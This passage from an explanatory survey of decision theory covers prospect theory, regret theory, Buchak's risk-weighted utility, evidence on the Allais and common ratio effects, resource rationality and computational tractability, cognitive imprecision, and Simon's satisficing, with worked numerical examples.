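Schechter's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006) describes a different reply, by the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj. They argue that Rabin's result is a problem only if utility attaches to a person's total wealth rather than to income. The axioms do not specify what an outcome is. If the woman's outcomes are gains and losses, her refusals at different levels of wealth all compare the same two utilities, those of gaining $11 and losing $10. The steps no longer form a chain, so she can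 refuse this bet while accepting an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $300.

Cox and Sadiraj are right that refusing small bets doesn't break independence, but their reply gives up the natural assumption that people care about what they end up with. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between 500 more for sure and an even chance of 1,000 more. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up 1,500 richer and an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer. In the first group 84% took the sure option, and in the second 69% took the gamble. Both majorities fit a utility function for gains and losses, but not one for final wealth, unless the two groups happened to have different tastes.

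### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's own theory, prospect theory, also starts from gains and losses, measured from a reference point that is usually the person's current position. It replaces utility with a value function v and probabilities with decision weights. In their 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman estimated both from the choices of 25 graduate students. For the median student, the value function was

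v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x dollars

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x dollars

so a loss mattered 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The weighting function for gains was

w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

and the one for losses had 0.69 in place of 0.61. For gains, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055, an even chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91. People who fit the formula therefore give small chances too much weight and treat near-certainty as much worse than certainty.

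With these numbers the theory predicts the common ratio effect. The value of $3,000 is about 1,148 and that of $4,000 about 1,478. In the first choice, an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.607, so the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.607 × 1,478, or about 898, and the person takes the sure $3,000. In the second choice, the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.261 × 1,478, or about 386, and the 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 0.291 × 1,148, or about 334, so she takes the chance of $4,000.

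The theory also explains why someone would refuse small bets, without Rabin's absurd consequence. An even chance of gaining $11 contributes 0.42 × 8.25, or about 3.5, and an even chance of losing $10 contributes 0.45 × −17.07, or about −7.7. The total is negative, so she refuses the bet. At the same odds, she would risk $10 for a prize above about $27, and $100 for a prize above about $274.

Overweighting small chances could also explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. On these estimates, people value a one in a thousand chance of winning $1,000 as much as a gift of about $8, although it pays $1 on average. They dislike the same chance of losing $1,000 as much as a sure loss of about $4. Friedman and Savage had attributed the same behaviour to the shape of the utility curve.

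When a lottery has several prizes, weighting each one separately can violate dominance, the principle that one should prefer a lottery that is at least as likely as another to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amount. Suppose that each of ten prizes, from $91 to $100, has a 10% chance. Each chance gets a weight of 0.186, so the weights add up to 1.86 and the lottery is rated above a sure $100, even though none of its prizes is more than $100. The 1992 version avoids this by ranking the prizes from best to worst. Each prize's weight is w of the chance of winning that much or more, minus w of the chance of winning more than that, so the weights for a lottery with only gains add up to one.

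Gneezy and colleagues derive what this rule implies for the Allais choices. A person prefers both A and D if

w(0.11)/w(0.10) < v($5m)/v($1m) < 1 + [1 − w(0.99)]/w(0.10).

If her weights equal the probabilities, both ends of the range are 1.1, so no value fits between them and the earlier contradiction returns. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, the range runs from about 1.05 to 1.47, so the Allais pattern is possible. But their value function makes $5 million about 4.1 times as good as $1 million, and someone with that function would choose B. To produce the Allais pattern, the value function must flatten much more among millions than it did in an experiment with prizes of a few hundred dollars. Gneezy and colleagues think it natural that multiplying a prize by five should seem less of an improvement as the prizes grow. If so, the Allais pattern should appear mainly at high stakes.

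### Regret theory

Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 goes home with nothing, knowing that she turned down a certain million. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and independently David Bell, proposed in 1982 that people foresee such regret and try to avoid it. In a simple form of the theory, a person goes through each way that events could turn out, compares what the two options would give her, and prefers A to B if

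p₁Q(u(a₁) − u(b₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(aₙ) − u(bₙ)) > 0.

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are what A and B would pay in case i, and pᵢ is the probability of that case. The function Q turns differences in utility into regret or relief, and large differences count more than proportionally. If Q left the differences unchanged, the formula would rank A and B as expected utility does.

Suppose that utility equals money in thousands of dollars and that Q squares each difference while keeping its sign. In the first common ratio choice, the sure $3,000 is better by 3 in the 20% of cases where the gamble fails, which adds 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 in its favour. The gamble is better by 1 in the other 80%, which adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in favour of the gamble. The person takes the $3,000 because 1.8 is greater than 0.8.

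In the second choice, suppose each option has a separate draw. There is a 20% chance that only the $3,000 option wins, which counts for 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 in its favour. There is a 15% chance that only the $4,000 option wins and a 5% chance that both win, which together count for 0.15 × 16 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.45 in favour of the $4,000 option. She therefore takes the chance of $4,000, as people tend to do.

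If one draw from 100 tickets settles both options, with tickets 1 to 25 paying $3,000 under one and tickets 1 to 20 paying $4,000 under the other, the chances of winning are the same as before. But the $4,000 option is now better by only 1 on twenty tickets, which counts for 0.2. The $3,000 option is better by 3 on five tickets, which counts for 0.45, so she prefers it. Regret theory therefore predicts that the common ratio effect will vanish when the same draw settles both options. It makes the same prediction for the Allais choices as set out in the table, because the two options in each choice pay the same on tickets 12 to 100.

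Early experiments seemed to confirm that the link between the draws matters. In 1993 Chris Starmer and Sugden found that a different effect produced much of this evidence. People like an option more when the experimenter shows one of its prizes as two separate chances of winning the same sum, even if the total chance is unchanged.

Regret theory gives up transitivity as well as independence. Suppose a person compares two options by squaring the difference between their payoffs on each roll of a die. X pays $10 on a 1 or 2, $20 on a 3 or 4, and $30 on a 5 or 6. For the same rolls, Y pays $20, $30 and $10, and Z pays $30, $10 and $20. X is $10 worse than Y on four of the six faces and $20 better on the other two. Once squared, the $20 difference counts four times as much as the $10 difference, so she prefers X to Y. For the same reason, she prefers Y to Z and Z to X, although all three give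 the same chance of each payoff. Her preferences between pairs are stable, but she has no ranking of the three options.

One could instead keep expected utility and include regret in the outcome, so that "nothing, after refusing a sure million" is worse than plain "nothing". This removes the contradiction in the Allais choices, but the regret may have to be very strong because it has only a 1% chance of occurring. If plain nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 1.2, someone will choose the sure million only if regret lowers the utility of nothing by more than 1, which is more than the million adds. If $5 million has a utility of 1.11, a regret of just over 0.1 is enough. The explanation is therefore most plausible for people to whom money beyond the first million hardly matters.

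An investigator should be able to find the regret in other choices, as with the shopper's taste for bargains. Jack Stecher and two co-authors (2020) propose a related explanation, that people dislike receiving nothing. They report experiments that support this "zero effect" and give little or no support to a special attraction to certainty. A low utility for $0 cannot by itself explain the Allais choices, since the contradiction holds for every utility function. The dislike would have to depend on the options. For example, it could count against B because B can leave a person with nothing and A cannot. If that is right, replacing nothing with a small prize should weaken the pattern even when one option is still certain.

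### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Prospect theory and regret theory describe how people choose, while the philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people can rationally weigh risk differently from how expected utility theory does. Her formula starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome. It then adds each step up in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that far and the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to improvements that they are unlikely to get.

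Suppose r(p) = p² for the woman whose utility is the square root of the dollars she wins. Her utility is 1,000 for $1 million and about 2,236 for $5 million. Option A is worth 1,000 to her, and option B is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,236, or about 992, so she prefers A. Option C is worth 0.11² × 1,000, or about 12, and D is worth 0.10² × 2,236, or about 22, so she prefers D. She therefore makes the Allais choices without any error or feeling of regret.

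Buchak argues that what a person should do depends on how much she wants each outcome, how likely each one is, and how she weighs a chance of something excellent against a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory allows only one way to make that last trade-off, but Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ about it, as they differ in what they want.

A defender of independence will say that ticket 50 can't be relevant to choosing between A and B, because it pays $1 million under both. Buchak answers that A guarantees $1 million, and that this guarantee is a feature of the whole option, not of any single ticket. They disagree about whether such features can matter in their own right, or only through what happens on each ticket.

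Buchak's view also implies that it can be rational to refuse free information. Suppose that someone offers to tell the woman, before she chooses between A and B, whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, A gives her $1 million and B gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She values that chance at (10/11)² × 2,236, or about 1,848, so she would take B. If it is not, both options pay $1 million. Accepting the information therefore gives her the same overall prospects as B, which she now values less than A. Unless she can commit herself to A, she will decline the information, and would even pay a little to avoid it. Buchak accepts this implication. Critics see it as a reason to keep independence, since free information seems to help a person choose better.

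Risk weighting can explain why someone refuses a single small bet without a sharply curved utility function, but *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to general alternatives to expected utility. One difficulty is that people already face other risks. Suppose the value of a woman's savings could rise or fall by thousands of dollars this month. A coin toss to lose $10 or win $11 hardly changes the overall spread of outcomes she faces, so risk weighting gives her almost no reason to refuse it. If she still refuses, either her utility function must be sharply curved, which brings back Rabin's problem, or she must be considering the bet apart from everything else she owns, as prospect theory usually assumes.

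### How much the patterns vary

If stable preferences produce the Allais pattern, it should appear where the formula for those preferences predicts it. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern fragile. People chose A with D significantly more often than B with C in 38 of the experiments, there was no significant difference in 27, and the reverse pattern prevailed in 16. The common ratio effect is somewhat more regular. In a separate study, Blavatskyy and colleagues found it in 85 of 143 experimental designs, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15.

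People's choices depend heavily on how experimenters present the options. The economist John Conlisk gave 236 people hypothetical choices with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. About 44% chose A and D, and 7% chose B and C. When he described the same options to another group as a sequence of steps, only 11% chose A and D, and 17% chose B and C. A formula that uses only prizes and overall probabilities cannot explain this change.

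The probabilities matter too. In Allais's example, moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points from the chance of the middle prize, adding ten to the chance of the top prize and one to the chance of nothing. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the reverse pattern is likely when an experiment splits the change evenly between the top prize and nothing. In one such experiment with real payments, B offered a 25% chance of a top prize about two and a half times the middle one, a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of nothing. Of the 70 participants, 44% chose B and C and 4% chose A and D. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, prospect theory predicts A and D here, so it is wrong about the direction of the departures as well as their frequency.

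Many of the strongest results came from hypothetical fortunes, so Gneezy and colleagues tested whether the Allais pattern persists when the money is real. They ran the experiment with students in Nairobi, where they could afford to pay sums that were large for the participants. In the high-stakes version, the smaller prize was 10,000 Kenyan shillings, about a month's income for the median participant, and the larger was 50,000. In the low-stakes version, both prizes were a hundredth as large. Each person who played for real money made only one choice, so that a second choice could not weaken the appeal of certainty in the first. Departures from expected utility became more common as the stakes rose, and choices for high hypothetical stakes predicted choices for high real stakes better than choices for low real stakes did.

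That result is some evidence against the idea that people maximise expected utility when the stakes are high, and it fits Allais's own explanation. In studies of the common ratio effect, however, larger real payments tend to go with fewer departures from expected utility. But half of the designs with real payments had top prizes of about $34 or less, so they provide little evidence about choices with life-changing stakes.

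It is harder to say which formula people's preferences follow. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² produces the Allais choices but can never produce the common ratio effect, because dividing both chances by the same number leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. Dividing both chances by four, for example, divides both weights by sixteen. A different function r can produce both patterns. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) studied the two kinds of choice together over a wide range of probabilities and prizes in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. They found regularities that conflict with the leading alternatives to expected utility, and proposed a new model based on "upside potential" to explain these regularities. Like Friedman and Savage's curve, the model needs testing on choices it was not designed to fit.

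## The view that people make the best use of limited thinking

Thinking takes time and effort that people could spend on something else. A couple who spend a year comparing mortgages may find a slightly cheaper one, but they pay rent in the meantime. Resource rationality is the thesis that people use the ways of thinking that bring the most expected utility after subtracting the value of the time and effort they take. If it is true, someone who breaks the axioms may be using a shortcut that serves her well overall, rather than showing an unusual attitude to risk or making a mistake she could easily avoid.

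### Why full maximisation is out of reach

Thirty yes-or-no decisions present only 60 options, but these form a billion combinations. A shopper who faces 60 such decisions has twice as many options to read about, but more than a quintillion combinations. If her preference in one decision depends on what she picks in the others, she may have to compare whole combinations, unless some clever method lets her avoid the search.

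Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proves that often no such method exists. He calls a way of choosing tractable if a computer could carry it out in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. This standard is generous, since even the hundredth power would meet it. Searching through every combination does not meet it, because each extra decision doubles the time.

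His simplest result concerns a person who faces many decisions at once and can combine any option in one with any option in another. Suppose that she always maximises expected utility, that her way of choosing is tractable, and that she does not care which decision a given amount comes from, as an investor may not care which share earned her a dollar. Unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, her utility function must then be a sum of separate parts:

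u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is what she gets from decision i. With such a function, she loses nothing by making each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow bracketing. She then evaluates 60 options instead of a billion combinations.

The conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Nobody has proved it, but Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it.

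The proof turns hard puzzles into everyday choices. Suppose a club must vote yes or no on each of 50 questions. Every member has an opinion on two of them and is content if at least one goes her way. Nobody knows a quick general method for finding the votes that content the most members. Now suppose a woman picks a "yes" or "no" ticket for each question. One member is then drawn at random, and each ticket that matches that member's opinion wins a piece of fruit. The woman can eat only one piece before the rest spoils, so she wants at least one ticket to win. Her chance of getting fruit equals the share of members who would be content if the club voted as she picked. If she could always maximise expected utility quickly, she could also solve the club's problem quickly. Camara constructs a similar conversion for every utility function that treats the decisions alike but is not a sum of separate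 parts.

The result is especially restrictive for money. If an investor cares only about her total income, her utility function can be a sum of separate parts only if it is a straight line, which makes her indifferent to risk. An investor whose utility is the square root of her total income cannot maximise expected utility tractably across all the sets of decisions she might face.

She could still bracket narrowly, considering each choice alone, but that may leave her much worse off. Suppose the woman who wants one piece of fruit gets a ticket for an apple and a ticket for a pear. She chooses heads or tails for each ticket, and one coin toss settles both. If she picks heads for the apple and tails for the pear, she is sure to get fruit. But if she considers each ticket alone, heads and tails look equally good, and a one-cent bonus on heads would lead her to pick heads for both, leaving her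 with no fruit half the time.

Camara shows that, for many goals like hers, a tractable chooser who obeys the axioms will get only a negligible fraction of the available utility from some sets of options. She can guarantee herself a decent fraction, such as half, by using an approximate method, but then her choices will not maximise expected utility for any utility function. Some of these methods involve choosing at random. If there are ten fruits and she tosses her own coin to pick each ticket, she constantly breaks the axioms and often passes up the one-cent bonus, but she loses very little because she gets something to eat 99.9% of the time.

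People can still consider some connections between decisions. In another of Camara's examples, a woman's needs for sunscreen and a winter coat both depend on where she lives. She can plan her purchases separately for each possible home, and then choose the home. Camara proves that, when the decisions are not interchangeable, a tractable maximiser can take account of some such connections, but only if there are not too many.

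The theorems are limited to how a person chooses across all the problems she might meet, since anyone could memorise the best answer to a single problem. They also concern the hardest cases, and the ones people usually meet may be easier. Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), replies that someone who finds the best option in 99% of cases and settles for a worse one in the rest may be choosing sensibly, but is not maximising expected utility, because the theory requires the best option every time. He is right about the theory, but defenders of the approximate view never claimed that people always meet that standard. The theorems rule out exact maximisation over many connected decisions, but they don't show how far short of it people fall.

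People do bracket narrowly in experiments. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 68% to 78% of participants as narrow bracketers, depending on the experiment, and only 6% to 13% as considering their decisions together. Intractability cannot be the direct cause, because laboratory problems usually combine only a few decisions, which a participant could work through on paper. A defender of resource rationality would say that participants brought to the laboratory a habit that saves them effort in daily life, where they face many more decisions. That is plausible, but it needs evidence that the effort saved in daily life outweighs the harm from worse decisions.

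### From the best act to the best procedure

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would always find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, used chess to argue that artificial intelligence researchers had the wrong standard of success. Researchers could instead require the best combination of thinking and acting in each decision, but working out how much to think also takes time and may be harder than the original problem.

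Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality, a standard that some program can always meet. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and environment if no other program the machine can run would do better there on average. A computer with limited memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, and at least one of them will have the best average result under tournament conditions. That program may still play some bad moves, because a program that avoided them might spend too long on other moves.

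In simple cases one can work out the best program. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that has several procedures for reading the address on a letter and loses a fixed amount of value for every second it takes. The best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting this time penalty. Suppose one procedure sorts 80% of letters correctly in one second and another sorts 95% correctly in four seconds. The slow procedure is better, by 0.87 to 0.78, if the penalty per second is 0.02 of the value of a correctly sorted letter, but the fast one is better, by 0.70 to 0.55, if the penalty is 0.1.

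Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. On their account, the best mental procedure for a situation is

h* = the h in H with the highest value of E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

H is the set of procedures that the person's brain can run, which excludes any method that needs more working memory than she has. The result is the decision or judgement that a procedure leads to, and u(result) is its utility to her. E is an average over what might happen, given her surroundings and what she knows at the start. The cost depends on t, the time the procedure takes; ρ, the amount of attention and memory it uses; and λ, what those resources would be worth per unit of time if she used them for something else.

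Suppose a woman values her full attention at $15 an hour, so spending 20 minutes comparing models carefully costs her $5. If careful comparison gets her a kettle worth $4 more to her on average than the first familiar brand, she should buy the familiar brand. If it gets her a washing machine worth $40 more, she should compare. Expected utility is still the standard, but it applies to the procedure she uses and not directly to the kettle she buys.

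She does not need to do this sum in the shop. In 1961 the economist George Stigler described shoppers who weigh the time it takes to visit another store against the money they might save. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most such problems, leaving people with simple rules that work well in the situations they usually meet. This makes the thesis more believable but harder to test in a laboratory, because a rule that works well on average can do badly on a problem designed to be unusual. Lieder and Griffiths also expect people's rules to be imperfect, since experience is limited. They think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and offer the formula as a method for building models of the mind, not as a standard for judging people.

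### How long to think

People also have to judge how likely things are, and here too they may be unable to compute exact answers. An investor may know how a company's accountants, managers and auditors produce its annual report without knowing how likely this particular report would be if the company were failing. Liu (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* that no tractable method always picks the action with the highest expected utility after a signal like this report, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. The proof relies on another standard but unproven conjecture, and the result holds even when only two signals are possible. If the number of possible signals is limited, though, the investor can get close to the best average result by simulating the process many times and seeing which conditions tend to produce the report she has read.

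Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked in *One and Done?* how many such simulations a person should run. In one of their examples, a driver must take either the bridge or the tunnel to the airport. She repeatedly imagines what today's traffic might be like, with each possibility coming up in proportion to its probability, and notes which route would be faster. Each imagined case is a sample, and she takes the route that is faster in most of her samples.

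Suppose that, given everything she knows, the bridge has a 70% chance of being faster. If q is the chance that most of her samples favour the bridge, she picks the faster route with probability

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

With one sample, q is 0.7, and she is right 58% of the time. With three samples, q is 0.784, and she is right about 61% of the time. Even a perfect reasoner would be right only 70% of the time, because the traffic is uncertain.

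Extra samples take time that she could use for other decisions. Suppose that each sample takes one second, that a correct choice earns $1 and a wrong one nothing, and that she makes decisions like this one after another. Her hourly earnings depend on how long it takes to carry out each choice:

| Samples | Right choices | Earnings per hour if acting takes 10 seconds | Earnings per hour if acting takes 100 seconds |
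|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $180 | $18.00 |
| 1 | 58% | $190 | $20.67 |
| 3 | 61% | $170 | $21.45 |
| 7 | 65% | $138 | $21.86 |

If acting takes 10 seconds, she earns the most by taking a single sample. If it takes 100 seconds, she earns more with three samples than with one, and the most with seven. Extra thought is more worthwhile when each action takes longer, because it then adds relatively little to the total time.

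The best number of samples also depends on how much a mistake loses. If a wrong choice loses her $1, five samples are best even when acting takes only 10 seconds. But the driver will not usually know beforehand that the odds are 70 to 30, and some choices are much clearer than that. Vul and colleagues averaged over all possible odds, counting each as equally likely. They found that even when a mistake loses as much as a correct choice earns, a single sample is best unless acting takes about ten times as long as sampling. On average across these odds, one sample gives the right answer two thirds of the time, compared with three quarters for a perfect reasoner.

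There is some evidence that people judge by samples. In a 2006 study that Vul and colleagues discuss, participants estimated everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best estimate from real data. But individual answers were spread out much as the real quantities are, as if each person had thought of one or a few examples. If everyone had calculated the best estimate and then made a small error, the answers would have clustered around that estimate.

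Sampling might also explain why people often fail to settle on the better of two options. Lieder and Griffiths note that when rewards are random, people who choose repeatedly tend to pick each option about as often as it gives a reward. Someone who takes one sample before each choice would do this, picking an option that is right 70% of the time on 70% of occasions. But this is hard to defend as an optimal policy when the choice is the same every time. A person could work out once which option is better and then keep picking it, which would take less thought than sampling afresh and make her right 70% of the time instead of 58%.

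### Why distorted values might pay

Resource rationality may also explain some of the curves that prospect theory only describes. In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues assume that people make unavoidable random errors when they compare options. They then ask how such a person should represent prizes and probabilities to earn as much as possible.

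Suppose a woman rates every gamble by its average payoff as a fraction of $100, and her comparisons follow the logit rule with an error scale of 0.02. In one choice, the gambles pay $4 and $9 on average, so their ratings differ by 0.05 and she picks the worse one about 7.6% of the time. In a second choice, they pay $64 and $81 on average, and she almost never picks the worse one. Her mistakes over the two choices cost her an average total of about 38 cents.

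Now suppose she takes the square root of both the prize and the probability before multiplying them. This gives the square root of the average payoff, so the order of the gambles doesn't change. The ratings become 0.2 and 0.3 in the cheap choice, and 0.8 and 0.9 in the expensive one. She now makes a mistake about 0.7% of the time in each, and her mistakes cost about 15 cents. The distortion makes her less precise in the expensive choice, where she had precision to spare, and more precise in the cheap one, where she had too little. Juechems and colleagues found by simulation that the best representation is undistorted when there is no noise, but that with noise both prizes and probabilities should be compressed in roughly this way.

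Compressing probabilities does not by itself reproduce prospect theory's weighting curve, which overweights small chances and underweights large ones. To get that shape, Juechems and colleagues had to assume that people also dislike uncertainty about the outcome. They multiplied each gamble's average payoff by 1 − H, where H measures how unpredictable the outcome is. H is zero for a certain outcome and about 0.69 for an even chance, so an even chance of $100, which pays $50 on average, is valued at only about $15. This penalty is heavy, and limits on people's thinking do not require it.

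Two experiments tested the idea by changing what people had to be uncertain about. In total, 200 people chose between gambles for real rewards. In each experiment, one group played out the gambles they picked, and the other always received the average payoff, so an 80% chance of 10 paid 8. The theory predicts that people paid the average will compress both prizes and probabilities, while people who bear the risk will weight probabilities in a way closer to what prospect theory describes.

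As predicted, two compressing curves fitted best in the group with sure payments, and prospect theory fitted better in the group with risky ones. In the second experiment, unlike the first, one option in every pair had a stated probability of 100%. This change should alter the best weighting curve for people who bear the risk. Their curve shifted in the predicted direction, although their distortions were somewhat weaker than the theory's optimum.

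People who faced no risk in these experiments still showed distortions, which a taste for safety cannot explain. The probability weights also changed with the method of payment, which suggests that they are not a fixed trait. But if people simply make larger errors when they multiply larger numbers, their choices will look as if they had compressed the values and then made errors of constant size. The fit therefore does not show that people compress values because doing so benefits them.

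### Caution from imprecise perception

When people judge at a glance which of two clouds of dots has more, their accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers. Telling 10 dots from 12 is about as hard as telling 100 from 120. This pattern would arise if the brain stored the logarithm of each number with a random error of constant size. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people have equally imprecise impressions of sums of money when they decide by intuition, even if they have read the exact figures.

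A sensible person allows for error in her impressions of sums of money. If a sum seems unusually large, error is probably part of the reason, so her best guess should lie between her impression and the sums she usually encounters. Suppose the logarithms of those sums have a standard deviation of 1 and her errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Her best guess should then give her impression a weight of β = 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8. If a prize seems twice as large as a sure sum, she should estimate it as only 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as large. An even chance of the prize then seems worth less than the sure sum, so she turns it down, even though she only wants to maximise her average winnings.

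The resulting rule, which Garcia (2019), in *Predicting Risk Attitudes from the Precision of Mental Magnitude Representation*, also sets out, gives the probability that she takes a chance p of winning X over a sure sum C:

P(gamble) = Φ([ln(X/C) − (1/β) ln(1/p)] / (√2 × ν))

Here ν is the size of her errors, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which equals 50% when the expression in brackets is zero. With the numbers above, she chooses a 50% chance of $20 over a sure $10 about 40% of the time. The prize must rise to $23.78 before she takes the gamble half the time. If her impressions were perfect, β would be 1 and a $20 prize would be enough.

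The rule depends only on the ratio of X to C, so she is equally cautious with small and large sums. The bet in Rabin's argument, an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, is the same as staking $10 for an even chance of getting back $21. If it were described that way, she would accept it about 43% of the time. For a $100 stake, she would accept more often than not once she stood to get back more than $238, so her reluctance to risk $10 does not commit her to turning down a chance at a billion dollars.

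In the usual models of random error, any caution has to come from the utility function. Khaw and colleagues put the error before the woman values her options, where it causes both her inconsistency and her caution. The same reasoning applies to losses. She underestimates how much worse a $20 loss is than a $10 loss, so she would usually take an even chance of losing $20 over a sure loss of $10. Kahneman and Tversky needed a separate assumption to explain why people gamble to avoid losses.

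But the explanation depends on how people think of a bet. If the woman directly compares a gain of $11 with an equally likely loss of $10, imprecision alone would not make her refuse. The $11 would seem larger slightly more often than not, so she would accept about 55% of the time. To explain people who usually refuse the bet in this form, the model needs a further assumption, such as the extra weight that prospect theory gives to losses.

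### The objection that limits can explain anything

Almost any behaviour can count as the best use of limited thinking if the limits are chosen to fit it. Suppose the driver takes only one sample when acting takes 100 seconds. If a sample takes one second, she should have taken seven. But an analyst could say that each of her samples takes 10 seconds, which would make one the best number. He could also say that she cannot remember several samples at once, or that she dislikes thinking about traffic. If he can choose these assumptions after watching her, he will never find her wasting thought. The same problem arises if he describes outcomes so finely that every choice maximises utility.

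Lieder and Griffiths's method allows this. A researcher defines the problem people face, assumes a set of mental operations and how much time and effort they take, derives the best procedure, and compares its predictions with what people do. If they differ, she revises her assumptions and tries again. Such revision is normal in science, but if researchers keep changing the assumed limits until people look optimal, the final fit is no evidence that people are optimal. Lieder and Griffiths therefore want researchers to base the limits on evidence. They also let a researcher stop while people still fall well short of the best procedure, provided she has made a reasonable attempt to get the limits right.

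The best reply to the objection is to measure the limits separately. In Khaw and colleagues' experiment, people who chose more randomly also tended to be more cautious about small gambles, as one would expect if imprecision causes both. Garcia and co-authors replicated this finding and, in a different task, measured how precisely people represent numbers. Those who were less precise chose between lotteries more randomly and more cautiously. In a follow-up, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford report that the amount of noise their model needs is consistent with the errors people make when they judge numbers and probabilities in other settings.

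Researchers can also change the limits and see whether choices change. Khaw and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Holger Gerhardt and co-authors in which people appeared more averse to risk when they chose under an additional mental load. In 2019 Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin found that people choose between lotteries more consistently when the payoffs vary over a narrower range, as we would expect if the mind can represent a narrow range more finely. If people simply had a fixed taste for risk, we would not expect either result.

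These findings are good evidence that mental limits affect how people choose under risk, but weaker evidence that people make the best use of those limits. Someone under mental load might take the sure sum only because it is easier to understand, without sensibly allowing for her own errors. Choices involving losses can distinguish the two explanations. If she prefers whatever is simple, load should also make her accept sure losses more often, but if she allows for errors in her impressions, load should make her gamble more to avoid them.

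The thesis is easiest to test when the experimenter controls how much people lose by taking longer. In one common task, people watch moving dots, judge whether more are going left or right, and earn points for correct answers. They can answer whenever they like, but slow answers leave time for fewer judgements. In 2006, Rafal Bogacz and co-authors calculated how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn points as fast as possible. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than this, so in this task people are not making the best use of their time, at least if points are all they care about.

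## The view that people do not maximise

Some researchers think that people are usually not trying to get the most of anything. This goes further than saying that people maximise imperfectly, because someone who takes too long over each judgement may still be trying to earn as many points as possible. Herbert Simon argued that people look for an option that is good enough and take it. Other psychologists argue that people often have no settled preferences, and work out what they want only when someone asks them to choose.

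### Searching for something good enough

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) replaces economic man with a simpler chooser, who sets a standard, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Economists call this satisficing.

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat and will take the first one worth at least 70 to her. Each viewing takes time and effort that she values at 10. The four flats on the market are worth 55, 72, 90 and 60 to her, in the order she would view them. She rejects the first and takes the second, which leaves her with 72 − 20 = 52. If she had viewed all four and gone back to the best, she would have had 90 − 40 = 50. Stopping at the third would have left her with 90 − 30 = 60, but she could not have known that after two viewings.

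If she had seen the same flats in reverse order, she would have taken the one worth 90 on her second viewing. So a satisficer's choice can depend on the order of her options, even if her tastes stay the same.

Stopping at a standard can also be the best policy. Suppose the woman knows that flats are spread evenly in value from 0 to 100, and that she can always go back to one she has seen. If the best flat so far is worth R, the next is better with probability (100 − R)/100, and when it is better the average gain is (100 − R)/2. Another viewing is worth the effort only if the expected gain is more than 10, so she should stop once R reaches the level at which

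(100 − R)² / 200 = 10

which is about 55.3. If there are plenty of flats to see, this standard leaves her with 55.3 on average after the cost of viewings. A standard of 70 leaves her with 51.7. A standard of 90 leaves her with −5, because she needs ten viewings on average to find a flat that good.

Simon's chooser therefore differs from a maximiser in how she sets her standard. A maximiser calculates it from how much flats vary and how much time and money it takes to view them. Simon's chooser might start from what her last flat was like, then raise her standard if good flats are easy to find and lower it if they are not.

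Simon also considered a man selling his house who regards any price above $15,000 as very satisfactory. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. But offers may come one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. If he accepts $16,000 today, he is not turning down $25,000, because nobody has offered it.

### How people search

In *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) points out that choices alone cannot test whether people satisfice. Whichever flat the woman takes, she may have seen it first and found that it met her standard. A researcher who knows which flats she looked at, and in what order, can test two predictions. She should choose the last flat she looked at, unless she has looked at them all. The quality of the best flat she has seen so far should also predict whether she keeps searching.

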